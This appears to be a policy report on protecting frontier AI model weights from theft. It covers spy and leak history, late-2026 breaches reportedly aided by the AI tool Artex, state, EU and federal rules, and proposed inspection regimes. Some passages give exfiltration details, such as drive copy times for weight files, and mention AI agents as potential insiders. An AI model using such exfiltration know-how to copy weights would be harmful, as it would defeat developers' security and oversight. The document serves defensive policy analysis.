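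Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who had fled to Britain and joined its bomb research, began passing information to the Soviets in 1941. He came to the US in late 1943 with a team of British scientists, and the Americans relied on Britain's vetting. In June 1945, six weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions and materials.

Theodore Hall, an American physicist, arrived at Los Alamos aged 18 and offered to help Soviet intelligence in the autumn of 1944. He told the Soviets about implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, also described implosion to them. Neither man knew that the other was a spy, so the Soviets could check one account against the other.

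Groves applied his rule least strictly at Los Alamos, where the spies did the most damage. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded him that the scientists would work faster if they could discuss each other's problems, and the laboratory held regular meetings for them to do so. Applying the rule more strictly might have limited what Fuchs and Hall learned, but it might also have delayed the bomb. OpenAI faces a smaller version of this tradeoff when it decides who belongs in each of its "tents".

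The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953. In 1951 a congressional committee estimated that spies had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated one to two years, and thought the supply of uranium did more than anything else to determine how fast the project moved. If so, Soviet physicists could have worked out much of the design themselves while they waited for uranium.

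These estimates probably understate what a thief would gain from model weights. Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Oak Ridge and Hanford took more than four-fifths. Fuchs and Hall gave away the design, but the Soviets still had to build the reactors and plants. A thief who copies weights gets the product of the most expensive stage. The bomb's design is closer to an AI developer's algorithmic insights than to its weights.

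### Snowden and the NSA

Edward Snowden was a contractor for the NSA in Hawaii, where his work as a system administrator gave him unusually broad access. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified files, most famously on the agency's surveillance programmes. A congressional committee later said that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, a figure he and his supporters dispute. The NSA had software meant to catch insiders who copied too much, but officials told Reuters that year that the agency had not yet installed it at his site.

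The NSA then promised to require two people for its administrators' most sensitive work and to reduce the number of people with such broad access. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully done either. For example, it had not extended the two-person rule to all of its data centres and equipment rooms.

This is discouraging for SL5, which relies on a two-person rule to protect the weights. The NSA had secret threat information, expert staff and a public disaster to learn from, but its own two-person rule still had gaps three years later. However, the NSA was trying to apply the rule across a huge organisation, and applying it to a single weight enclave would be a much smaller job.

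### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. An insider may have taken them, or an NSA hacker may have left them on a machine the agency was using for an attack. Investigators looked at Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home up to 50 terabytes of data over about 20 years, the equivalent of up to 30 copies of a 1.65-terabyte weight file. Prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the group.

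One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The group published it in April 2017. By May, North Korean hackers had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In June, Russian military hackers used it in the NotPetya attack, which the White House later estimated caused $10 billion in damage.

The leak of EternalBlue is probably the clearest modern example of proliferation from a government's own stockpile. The NSA built it for its spies, and within three months of its publication two hostile states had used it. Microsoft had a patch ready in March, so anyone who installed it was safe, but no single patch would protect against a stolen model that can find new flaws.

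An agency can also lose a tool by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had begun using versions of some of these NSA tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack.

### What the CIA found out about itself

In spring 2016 an employee of the CIA's hacking unit, the Center for Cyber Intelligence, stole its tools. The agency found out in March 2017, when WikiLeaks started publishing documents about them under the name Vault 7. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the theft, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

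The CIA's internal reviewers called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. They could only estimate that it involved between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the agency had no software recording what people did on the affected network. Senator Ron Wyden (2020) attached a redacted excerpt of the review to a letter to the director of national intelligence, after the Justice Department had used it as evidence in court.

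The specialised network was separate from the CIA's main system. A former intelligence official, cited in Roskomsvoboda's *Разработавший хакерские инструменты Центр киберразведки ЦРУ допустил собственный взлом и утечки*, said that it was in its own building and that the CIA strictly limited who could enter. But people inside shared administrators' passwords, could look at old data indefinitely and faced no effective controls on removable drives. The unit had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another. Schulte's lawyers cited these weaknesses to argue that any of hundreds of employees and contractors could have reached the same material.

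The reviewers blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". The unit was under pressure to produce new tools, as AI developers are to produce new models. Its network had the agency's formal security approval and met every CIA requirement of the time, so a certificate would have been falsely reassuring. According to the review, the people who ran such systems could decide "how or if they will police themselves". A government that took over an AI project would need inspectors who did not answer to the project's managers.

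The CIA also admitted that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and kept the tools secret, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". It thought this was also true of the vast majority of data on its specialised systems. It learned of the theft only because WikiLeaks made it public, which a state that stole model weights would not want to do.

Wyden argued that these problems went beyond one unit. In 2014 Congress had let the Department of Homeland Security set minimum cybersecurity rules for federal agencies but exempted the intelligence agencies, expecting them to do better on their own. In January 2019 CISA gave civilian agencies ten days to add a second login check to the accounts that control their web addresses, after a hacking campaign that security companies had attributed to Iran. Wyden wrote that the intelligence agencies had not done so 15 months later. He also cited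 press reports that their top secret network did not require a second check. This is less dangerous on a closed network than on the internet, but it makes it easier for an insider with a colleague's password to log in as that colleague. His letter is from 2020, so the agencies may have fixed these faults since.

### The breaches of late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used an AI tool to help them break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The report relies on US officials who said they had become "more confident" that China-linked hackers were responsible. Reuters repeated the claims without confirming them. Its story, published by The Straits Times as *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, says that CISA and the FBI declined to comment and that a Chinese embassy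 spokesperson rejected the accusation. Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* says that no agency had publicly said who was responsible by that evening and that it is unclear how serious the breaches were.

The CIA system was unclassified, though some reports describe the networks as "sensitive". The agency and other spy services used the system to analyse public and commercially available information. KSL's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* reports that an anonymous source told the Associated Press that the breach exposed nothing classified and that the problem was over. Volz, Pager and Barnes report in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that the intruders probably exposed other agencies' data too. The breach may still have been useful to a spy. A security adviser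 quoted in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* said that analysts' searches could reveal what US intelligence was looking for, and that such systems are hard to protect because they need internet access to work.

The FBI system was the National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share outstanding warrants and details of suspects and missing people. Greig (2026) notes in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* that a criminal group had broken into the bureau's job site in September and allegedly stolen information on every FBI employee.

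A Chinese engineer released the AI tool Artex in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, but hackers adapted it for attacks. It typically makes repeated attempts to exploit known flaws that targets have not fixed, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. An agency that installed its updates promptly would have been much harder to break into this way.

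CISA has confirmed part of the story. Its bulletin *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the agency responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies in which attackers used Artex or similar tools. It says these tools let hackers use their existing techniques faster and against more targets. The bulletin names no victims and no country. The FBI had warned on 13 November that intruders using Artex sometimes gained high-level access in under three hours. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's alert did not connect the tool with the breaches at US agencies or blame China for them.

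Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation and Justice also disclosed breaches that autumn. Even if the New York Times is right in every detail, these breaches are evidence about the government's ordinary networks, where it would not keep model weights. The government could still guard a single building well, even if it is careless with thousands of office systems.

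But if the government helps protect AI developers, it will hold information about them, and some of that could end up on ordinary networks. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which ran background checks for federal jobs, revealed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people. The files included security clearance questionnaires, which listed applicants' debts and foreign contacts. US officials blamed China. If the government vetted everyone with access to a frontier model's weights, a similar theft would give a foreign intelligence service a list of people to recruit and a good idea of how to approach each one.

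CISA may also have too few people for the work that some plans would give it. Nevo, for example, wants it to help teach AI developers to audit their code. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency has shrinking resources and a smaller role. By December, CISA had gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader.

### Secrets that held

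The government has also kept some large projects secret for a long time. It launched Hexagon spy satellites from 1971 to 1986 and did not declassify the programme until 2011, although more than 1,000 people had worked on the cameras at one company in Connecticut. The F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, first flew in 1981, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988, when it already had dozens. In the meantime, the aircraft's existence more or less leaked, but its design did not. A toy company sold a model of a supposed American stealth fighter with the wrong shape.

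The Air Force kept the F-117 at a remote base in Nevada and flew it only at night. Few outsiders saw the aircraft or the satellites up close, so both projects are a better precedent for an AI model kept at an isolated site than for one sold to the public.

A secret kept from the public may still have reached a foreign government. From 1943, US codebreakers worked on Soviet intelligence cables in a project later called Venona, which the government did not reveal until 1995. The Soviets learned of it in the 1940s from William Weisband, an agent of theirs who worked with the codebreakers, so the secrecy failed if its purpose was to keep the project from Moscow.

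### Why the record is biased

Publicly known cases are an unrepresentative sample of how well the US government keeps secrets. Snowden, the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks all wanted publicity, so their cases are widely known. The public can't see the secrets that the government is still keeping, which makes its security look worse than it is. Undetected thefts are also missing from the public record, and this has the opposite effect.

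These two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose the government runs 100 secret programmes and foreign spies steal secrets from 20 of them. If the public eventually learns about ten of the thefts and 20 of the programmes that had no theft, a third of the known cases are failures. If it learns about only two of the thefts and the same 20 successes, the share is 9%. The true rate is 20% both times, and someone who sees only the public record can't tell whether the failure rate in it is too high or too low.

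Some thefts took decades to become public. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, worked at Oak Ridge as a radiation safety technician, which gave him access to much of the site. The public learned about him in 2007, when Russia honoured him after his death. Oscar Seborer, the fourth known Soviet spy at Los Alamos, came to public attention in 2019.

The US caught Fuchs largely because the Soviets had made a mistake in encrypting their cables, which let the Venona codebreakers read some of them. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the US who had covert ties to Soviet intelligence according to the cables, and investigators never identified about half of them. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he never faced trial, partly because the government did not want to reveal its source.

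### Files and people

| Loss | What the thief took | How it got out | Time before the government knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1944–45 | Knowledge and short written descriptions | Scientists met Soviet couriers | About five years |
| Snowden, 2013 | A large collection of documents | An administrator copied them | Months, until he went public |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016 | Software tools | Not public | Not public |
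| Vault 7, 2016 | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes of tools and documents | An employee copied them from a separate network | About a year, until WikiLeaks went public |

The three modern losses involved files, and weights are files too. The CIA's review gives some support to the idea that size protects weights. The unit kept the final versions of its tools in a "Gold folder" of several terabytes. The reviewers judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, partly because its size made it harder to take out. The folder was also better protected than the rest, so its size may not have been the main protection.

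A model's size protects it much better against a hacker on a slow connection than against an employee with a portable drive. At 500 megabytes a second, a realistic speed for a good drive, copying the 1.65-terabyte model takes 55 minutes, and copying a model compressed to 144 gigabytes takes about five. A cap on outgoing network traffic doesn't prevent this. The developer has to stop staff from connecting drives, record what they copy and search staff on the way out, and the CIA's hacking unit failed to do the first two.

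None of this would have stopped Fuchs or Hall, who carried the most important information in their heads. A single project can be more vulnerable than several to the theft of such knowledge. Los Alamos brought the best bomb designers together and let them talk freely, so a spy there could learn about nearly the whole design. If five AI developers keep their methods from one another, a spy at one company learns mainly that company's methods. If they merged and let their researchers share everything, one spy would have access to all five companies' knowledge. If the merged project restricted sharing, it would lose much of the benefit of merging.

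## What governments require of AI developers and what help they give

The US government has so far taken little direct responsibility for protecting private companies' model weights. Federal policy consists mostly of offers that companies may decline. As of December 2026, the two main laws requiring leading Western developers to secure their weights are California's and the European Union's. Similar laws in New York and Illinois will take effect on 1 January 2027.

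### State and European law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from tampering or unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

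That wording covers every attacker from a bribed engineer to a foreign intelligence service, but it doesn't set a level of protection. A company that promises only to stop criminals complies if it keeps that promise, while one that promises to stop states breaks the law if it doesn't take the steps it described. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise promising less. A company can also lower its own standard if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

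SB 53 provides for no inspectors. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company under these duties. Companies may redact details that would help a thief, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders with little to check. The attorney general's best source of information may be employees, since the law protects staff who manage these risks if they report a violation.

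The reporting rule has a bigger gap. A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model just to study it, nobody would be injured, so the company could legally choose not to tell the state about the theft.

New York's legislature initially set a higher standard in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill called for reasonable protection against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) favoured the bill because it would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. The amended version allows fines of up to $1 million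 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois imposes a more direct duty. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the act Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires large developers to adopt safeguards against theft of weights, tampering and unauthorised access. A regulator can therefore assess whether the safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company kept its commitments. But without an agreed standard for what is adequate, a developer can argue that it does what its rivals do, and by Rosen's account the two leading developers do not fully meet SL3.

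The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most developers rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects.

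The EU's code of practice therefore requires protection against states only if the developer expects them to try to steal its weights. A frontier developer would struggle to claim that it expects no such attempt, since Anthropic has publicly discussed the possibility. The code's measures include registering every place that holds the weights, encrypting them and checking the backgrounds of staff with access. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from it. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the law.

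The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys, which could eventually add a federal requirement for developers. The most sensitive systems would need protection against highly capable attackers. The Pentagon is supposed to build on existing programmes such as CMMC, but it suspended CMMC's outside checks in July. The rules would apply to developers through their defence contracts, so the government would have little leverage over a developer that could do without the Pentagon's money.

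### Washington's voluntary approach

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among the government's aims but imposes no security requirements on developers. The NSA uses a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the government must protect the model during that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order's main purposes are hardening federal systems and working with companies on AI security.

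Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create compulsory licences for new models. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created them without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. A president who tried to impose a security standard on developers by order would face the same problem.

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but had still not published it by 13 October (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). So outsiders can't tell whether it includes any expectations for developers' own security.

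The government can put heavy pressure on AI developers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that officials had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials used export law for a purpose it wasn't designed for, without an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

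Both complaints are mainly about releases. For weight security, it matters more that the government used its strongest tool to control who could use a model. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Such a ban does not stop a foreign spy from copying the weights. The same legal power could in principle do more. In January 2025 the Biden administration used export law to require a licence for sending the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, and it set security conditions for some overseas data centres. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

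Trump offers developers help in a separate document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. He gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes this as an attempt to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries while speeding up the government's use of AI.

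Trump wants agencies to have the best models from several companies quickly, and he wants no company to be able to switch off a model that the armed forces depend on. The surest way to guarantee the second is to keep a copy on government systems. That can conflict with preventing theft, because every copy is another one to protect, and the government's record suggests that the security of its networks varies a good deal.

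The heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made further promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could improve weight security a lot if there were a standard to audit against.

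### NIST's draft for AI data centres

In July 2026, NIST released a draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storing data, managing the machines and connecting to the outside world. It lists 14 kinds of threat and challenge and suggests measures such as continuously rechecking every user and device, using confidential computing, and requiring a person to approve critical actions. It also counts AI agents as potential insiders, which fits what happened at OpenAI in July.

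Guo and Tomlinson mention that states might plant back doors in hardware or target a data centre's gateway. Unlike RAND, they don't grade attackers by strength or match measures to them, so an operator could follow every suggestion and still not know whether its data centre would stop an intelligence service or only a criminal gang. They note that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, but they don't suggest a rate.

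The draft is also deliberately limited to the computing environment. It leaves the site, the building, the power and cooling systems, the staff and the supply chain to a separate NIST effort, and a state can attack through any of these.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compares the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. Its main finding is that these standards still provide a good foundation but were not designed for AI training. The table compares the gaps the paper identifies with NIST's July draft.

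| Gap in the older standards | Treatment in NIST's draft |
|---|---|
| Traffic between chips is too heavy for ordinary inspection | An account of the problem, with general advice to monitor |
| An intruder in the management network can reach a whole cluster | A detailed account of the threat, with hardware checks as a partial answer |
| Firmware and hardware come from a few suppliers | Firmware threats covered, most supply-chain protection left for later |
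| Checkpoints, the copies saved during training, are portable copies of the model | Mainly a way to recover from faults |
| A company may not want to stop an expensive training run to investigate an alarm | Advice on logs and on recovering from faults, but no rule on when to stop |
| Stray emissions can reveal secrets to a state | Left for later, with the rest of the building |

NIST has therefore described much of the problem, but it hasn't yet explained how to solve the parts that matter most against a state. Checkpoints are probably the oddest omission, since a thief who takes one may get nearly everything in the finished weights file. The Foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as one of a developer's most privileged systems. It also suggests adapting SP 800-53, which RAND did for its SL3 list six months later.

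The draft is voluntary for private companies, but government contracts may come to require it. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that earlier NIST publications ended up in such contracts, and it expects this one to influence procurement too. SP 800-171 became a contract requirement this way, and over the following years the Pentagon found that contractors had not followed it.

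### What only a government can supply

Companies can buy most of what they need for SL3. The June memorandum offers several of the things they can't buy at any price.

| Service | Why a company can't provide it alone | Offer in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret threat information | Intelligence agencies collect it and can't publish it | Sharing threat intelligence |
| Deeper background checks | Companies have no access to intelligence files, and state law limits their enquiries | Help with vetting, with no promise of full clearances |
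| Counter-intelligence | A company can't tap a suspected spy's phone or follow his handler abroad | None by name |
| Expert attack teams | Private testers lack the agencies' secret methods | Joint exercises |
| Research with military or intelligence value | Some of the technology is secret | Joint projects that industry can't undertake alone |

The help in the last column is only an offer, because the memorandum lists what the partnerships "may include" and the help depends on agencies having the money. The White House list also covers technical support like the kind defence contractors receive, and help with the physical security of data centres.

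There is little public evidence that the government has delivered help to developers, though it certainly helps with some things. In 2025, for example, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then repaired. That protected the product's users more than the weights. Under the June order, the Treasury was also supposed to set up a clearinghouse with companies to find and repair software flaws, which would protect developers along with everyone else.

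Rosen's remarks give the best indication of whether developers are receiving the more secret services. In comments that The Free Press Journal reported on 5 December, two months after the memorandum's deadline, she was still arguing that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise. This suggests that at least one of the two leading developers was not yet getting everything on the list, although a working programme might exist without her mentioning it, since much of it would be secret.

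Politics may be part of the difficulty. Since February the Pentagon has fought in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress. The Pentagon is also one of the departments meant to form the partnerships that could give Anthropic secret warnings and help with vetting. Anthropic has reason to worry about what officials will do with a list of its weaknesses, and officials may be slow to share secrets with a company they have called a risk. Participation is voluntary, so either side can decline to take part.

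### The main proposals

IAPS recommends a security standard for AI data centres that starts with current best practice and tightens in phases until it protects against the most capable states. The recommendation is based on interviews with and other input from 21 experts in computer and hardware security. Governments could use the standard in their purchasing and export rules, and developers could show their grades to insurers and investors. IAPS wants the standard soon because companies are building quickly and some protections are much cheaper to include in a new building than to add later.

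It also recommends that Western governments fund neglected research, such as protecting AI chips from attackers who measure their emissions, and move production of key components out of China. Another recommendation would close the gap in California's law by having companies share incidents and near misses with the government, either under federal reporting rules for critical infrastructure or through a voluntary arrangement. Reports of near misses are useful because an attack method that failed at one developer may work at another.

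A phased standard could stall in its first phase. The Pentagon's rules for contractors show how slowly a government can move from writing a requirement to checking compliance. If the first phase requires roughly SL3, developers could be certified for years while remaining vulnerable to attacks by states. Even the last phase might not keep states out, since IAPS itself observes that foreign attackers often breach high-security government systems. Still, a standard that goes no further than SL3 would be better than none.

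In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged federal energy regulators to connect data centres to the grid faster if they accept strong security rules and can cut their power use when supply is short. Developers badly want faster connections because the queue is long. Requests to the utility Dominion total about 70 gigawatts, nearly three times its record peak demand. A developer that could get power a year before its rivals would probably agree to many inspections.

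As written, though, this bargain would not protect weights. IFP worries that hackers could destabilise the grid by making a data centre's demand jump or drop by gigawatts in a fraction of a second, so its conditions cover systems such as cooling and load control. The regulators are responsible for grid reliability, so a condition about model weights might need a new law. The reward also comes only once, when the data centre is connected. After that, the government needs some way to withdraw the benefit, and cutting off the power would be a drastic response to a lapse such as a missing login check.

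A developer could also avoid the bargain by generating its own electricity or building abroad. IFP says current delays are one reason companies do both. The bargain applies to buildings, but many thefts begin with a person or supplier elsewhere.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is more useful on enforcement. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with required safeguards, as the government does for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as supervisors do at large banks. Six months looks optimistic, since NIST's first draft on data centres doesn't contain any levels yet. Resident examiners are a sound idea, and a practical one with five developers.

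### Mandate, subsidy or direct help

A mandate would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down to improve security. It is also the only one of the three that binds unwilling companies, and the company with the weakest security matters most. But a mandate can't supply a tamper-proof chip that nobody has designed, or information about which of a company's engineers a foreign intelligence service has approached.

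Subsidies are harder to justify for the developers, which can raise billions. A government that paid a developer to adopt SL3 would mostly be funding work that the company could afford and should have done already. Public money makes more sense for research that every developer would use, because no single company has enough reason to pay for it. It also makes more sense for small suppliers, because a modest grant to one might close an easy route for attackers into several developers.

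Direct government help is essential at SL4 and above, and much of it takes few extra resources to give to five companies instead of one. For example, the government can send all of them the same warning about a foreign spy service on the same day. Staff are scarcer and harder to share. An elite team that spends three months testing one developer's security by attacking it can't test another's during that time, and the government would also need that team for its own networks. Voluntary help also tends to go to the companies that already take security seriously.

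The best policy is probably to mandate SL3 now and provide direct help and shared research to make a later SL4 mandate realistic. The main argument against waiting on SL4 is that states are the attackers people worry about most. But a government that mandated SL4 now would have no detailed list of controls to enforce.

### A rule requiring SL4 of five developers

If Congress decided to require SL4 anyway, it would first have to choose an agency and give it clear authority, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The rule might face fewer free-speech objections than requiring a licence to publish a model would, since it makes developers guard files and doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

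The law also has to define which models it covers. A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, as in California, is easy to apply but becomes outdated. If the trend reported by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues holds, a developer could match a model at that threshold two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations, and the rule would not apply. The NSA's test for covered frontier models would follow capability more closely, but it measures only hacking ability, so it could miss a model that was useless at hacking but very good at biology. The rule would need both a computing threshold that falls over time and a wider set of tests.

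The duty itself can't simply repeat RAND's definition. "Likely to thwart most standard operations by states" describes a result that nobody can observe, and a developer could argue about it in court for years. The rule would need specific controls. RAND's detailed list covers only SL3, so officials would have to write the SL4 version, preferably with a fast way to change it. A workable text might contain these duties:

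- Keep a register of every copy of the weights, including copies at cloud companies, and hold each one to the same controls.
- Cap the total data that can leave each site, at a rate based on the smallest size to which a thief could compress the model.
- Report any suspected access to the weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
- Let government teams attack the system, and repair what they find by a fixed date.

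The first duty would keep a developer from securing its main building but neglecting a rented one. It would also be the hardest duty to meet for companies that serve the public from many data centres, and some would have to serve their best model from fewer of them. Developers would lobby hard against it.

Six resident inspectors per developer could check the register, the access logs and the staff rules all year, but they could not establish that the whole arrangement works. The attack teams are meant to test that. Suppose a routine state operation has a 5% chance of success against a well-protected developer and a 30% chance against one that only appears to meet SL4. If a team as good as the state makes four independent attempts a year on each, the first developer has an 81% chance of stopping all four. The second has a 24% chance, so it would pass in about one year in four.

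Twelve attempts a year would cut that to about 1%, but would also catch the good company 46% of the time. The agency would therefore have to require repairs after one successful attack, and penalize only companies that fail often or don't make the repairs.

Realistic attacks also take a lot of staff. RAND's figure for a routine state operation is 100 specialists, so four a year against each of five developers would occupy 2,000, far more than the government could spare. In practice the team would run shorter tests, perhaps starting from inside the network as if a spy had already got in. Such tests find many faults with less staff time, but they provide weaker evidence about whether a full operation would succeed.

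The expected fine for breaking a security rule has to exceed the cost of complying with it. If SL4 hypothetically cost a developer $500 million a year, a $1 million fine would be too small to deter it. A fine of 3% of revenue, as in the EU, would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $300 million, so the company would still save money by breaking the rule. If resident inspectors raised that chance to 90%, the expected fine would be $540 million, slightly more than the cost of compliance.

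A fine also leaves the weights at the faulty site, so the agency would need the power to order a developer to remove them until it had repaired the fault. This power would be much easier to use than a threat to close the company. Such an order would still be painful if the site were the developer's largest, and the developer would tell Congress that China was about to overtake it. The Pentagon gave in to a milder version of that argument with CMMC.

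The most likely result would be waivers, usually requested by the company furthest behind on security. In the earlier example of four uneven projects, bringing the weakest up to the standard of the others cut the chance of at least one theft from 24.7% to 7.8%. A waiver for that company would leave the chance at 24.7%.

Even if every developer complied, the rule would protect against a state's routine operations but not its top-priority ones. It would also create dangerous records, because inspectors would hold an up-to-date list of the weaknesses at all five developers. The rule would not cover foreign developers, and it would not stop an American developer from publishing its weights unless Congress restricted that as well.

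## Spread without theft

Even if every developer's weights were perfectly secure, frontier abilities would still spread, only later. A rival could train on a model's answers, hire people who know its developer's methods, or work those methods out independently. A group that can't build models could wait for someone to publish a comparable one, and by most recent estimates that wait is four to seven months.

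### The agencies' warning

The US government's most detailed accusation of copying without theft is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September. The agencies accuse six companies of drawing billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory covers the models and purposes in the table, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) gives the details for Z.AI.

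| Company | American models it used, among others | Reported purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 | Reasoning, writing and legal work for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 | Software engineering and mathematics for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Claude Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5 | Coding and customer service |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning and coding for M2 |
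| StepFun | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding and work as an agent for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

American developers restrict access by region, so the companies allegedly bought access through grey-market resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The companies also shared pools of premium subscriptions among their own developers. When an American company blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

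The agencies published no account records, perhaps to protect their sources, and some of their details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek used 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't released until 29 September 2025, according to a table by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. DeepSeek released the first versions of V3 and R1 before any of the listed Claude models existed, so those models could have helped only with later updates. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main claim. OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see their own traffic, had already accused three of the six companies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports.

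Four of the companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI) did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The state-run Global Times also said, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, that the advisory contained no evidence.

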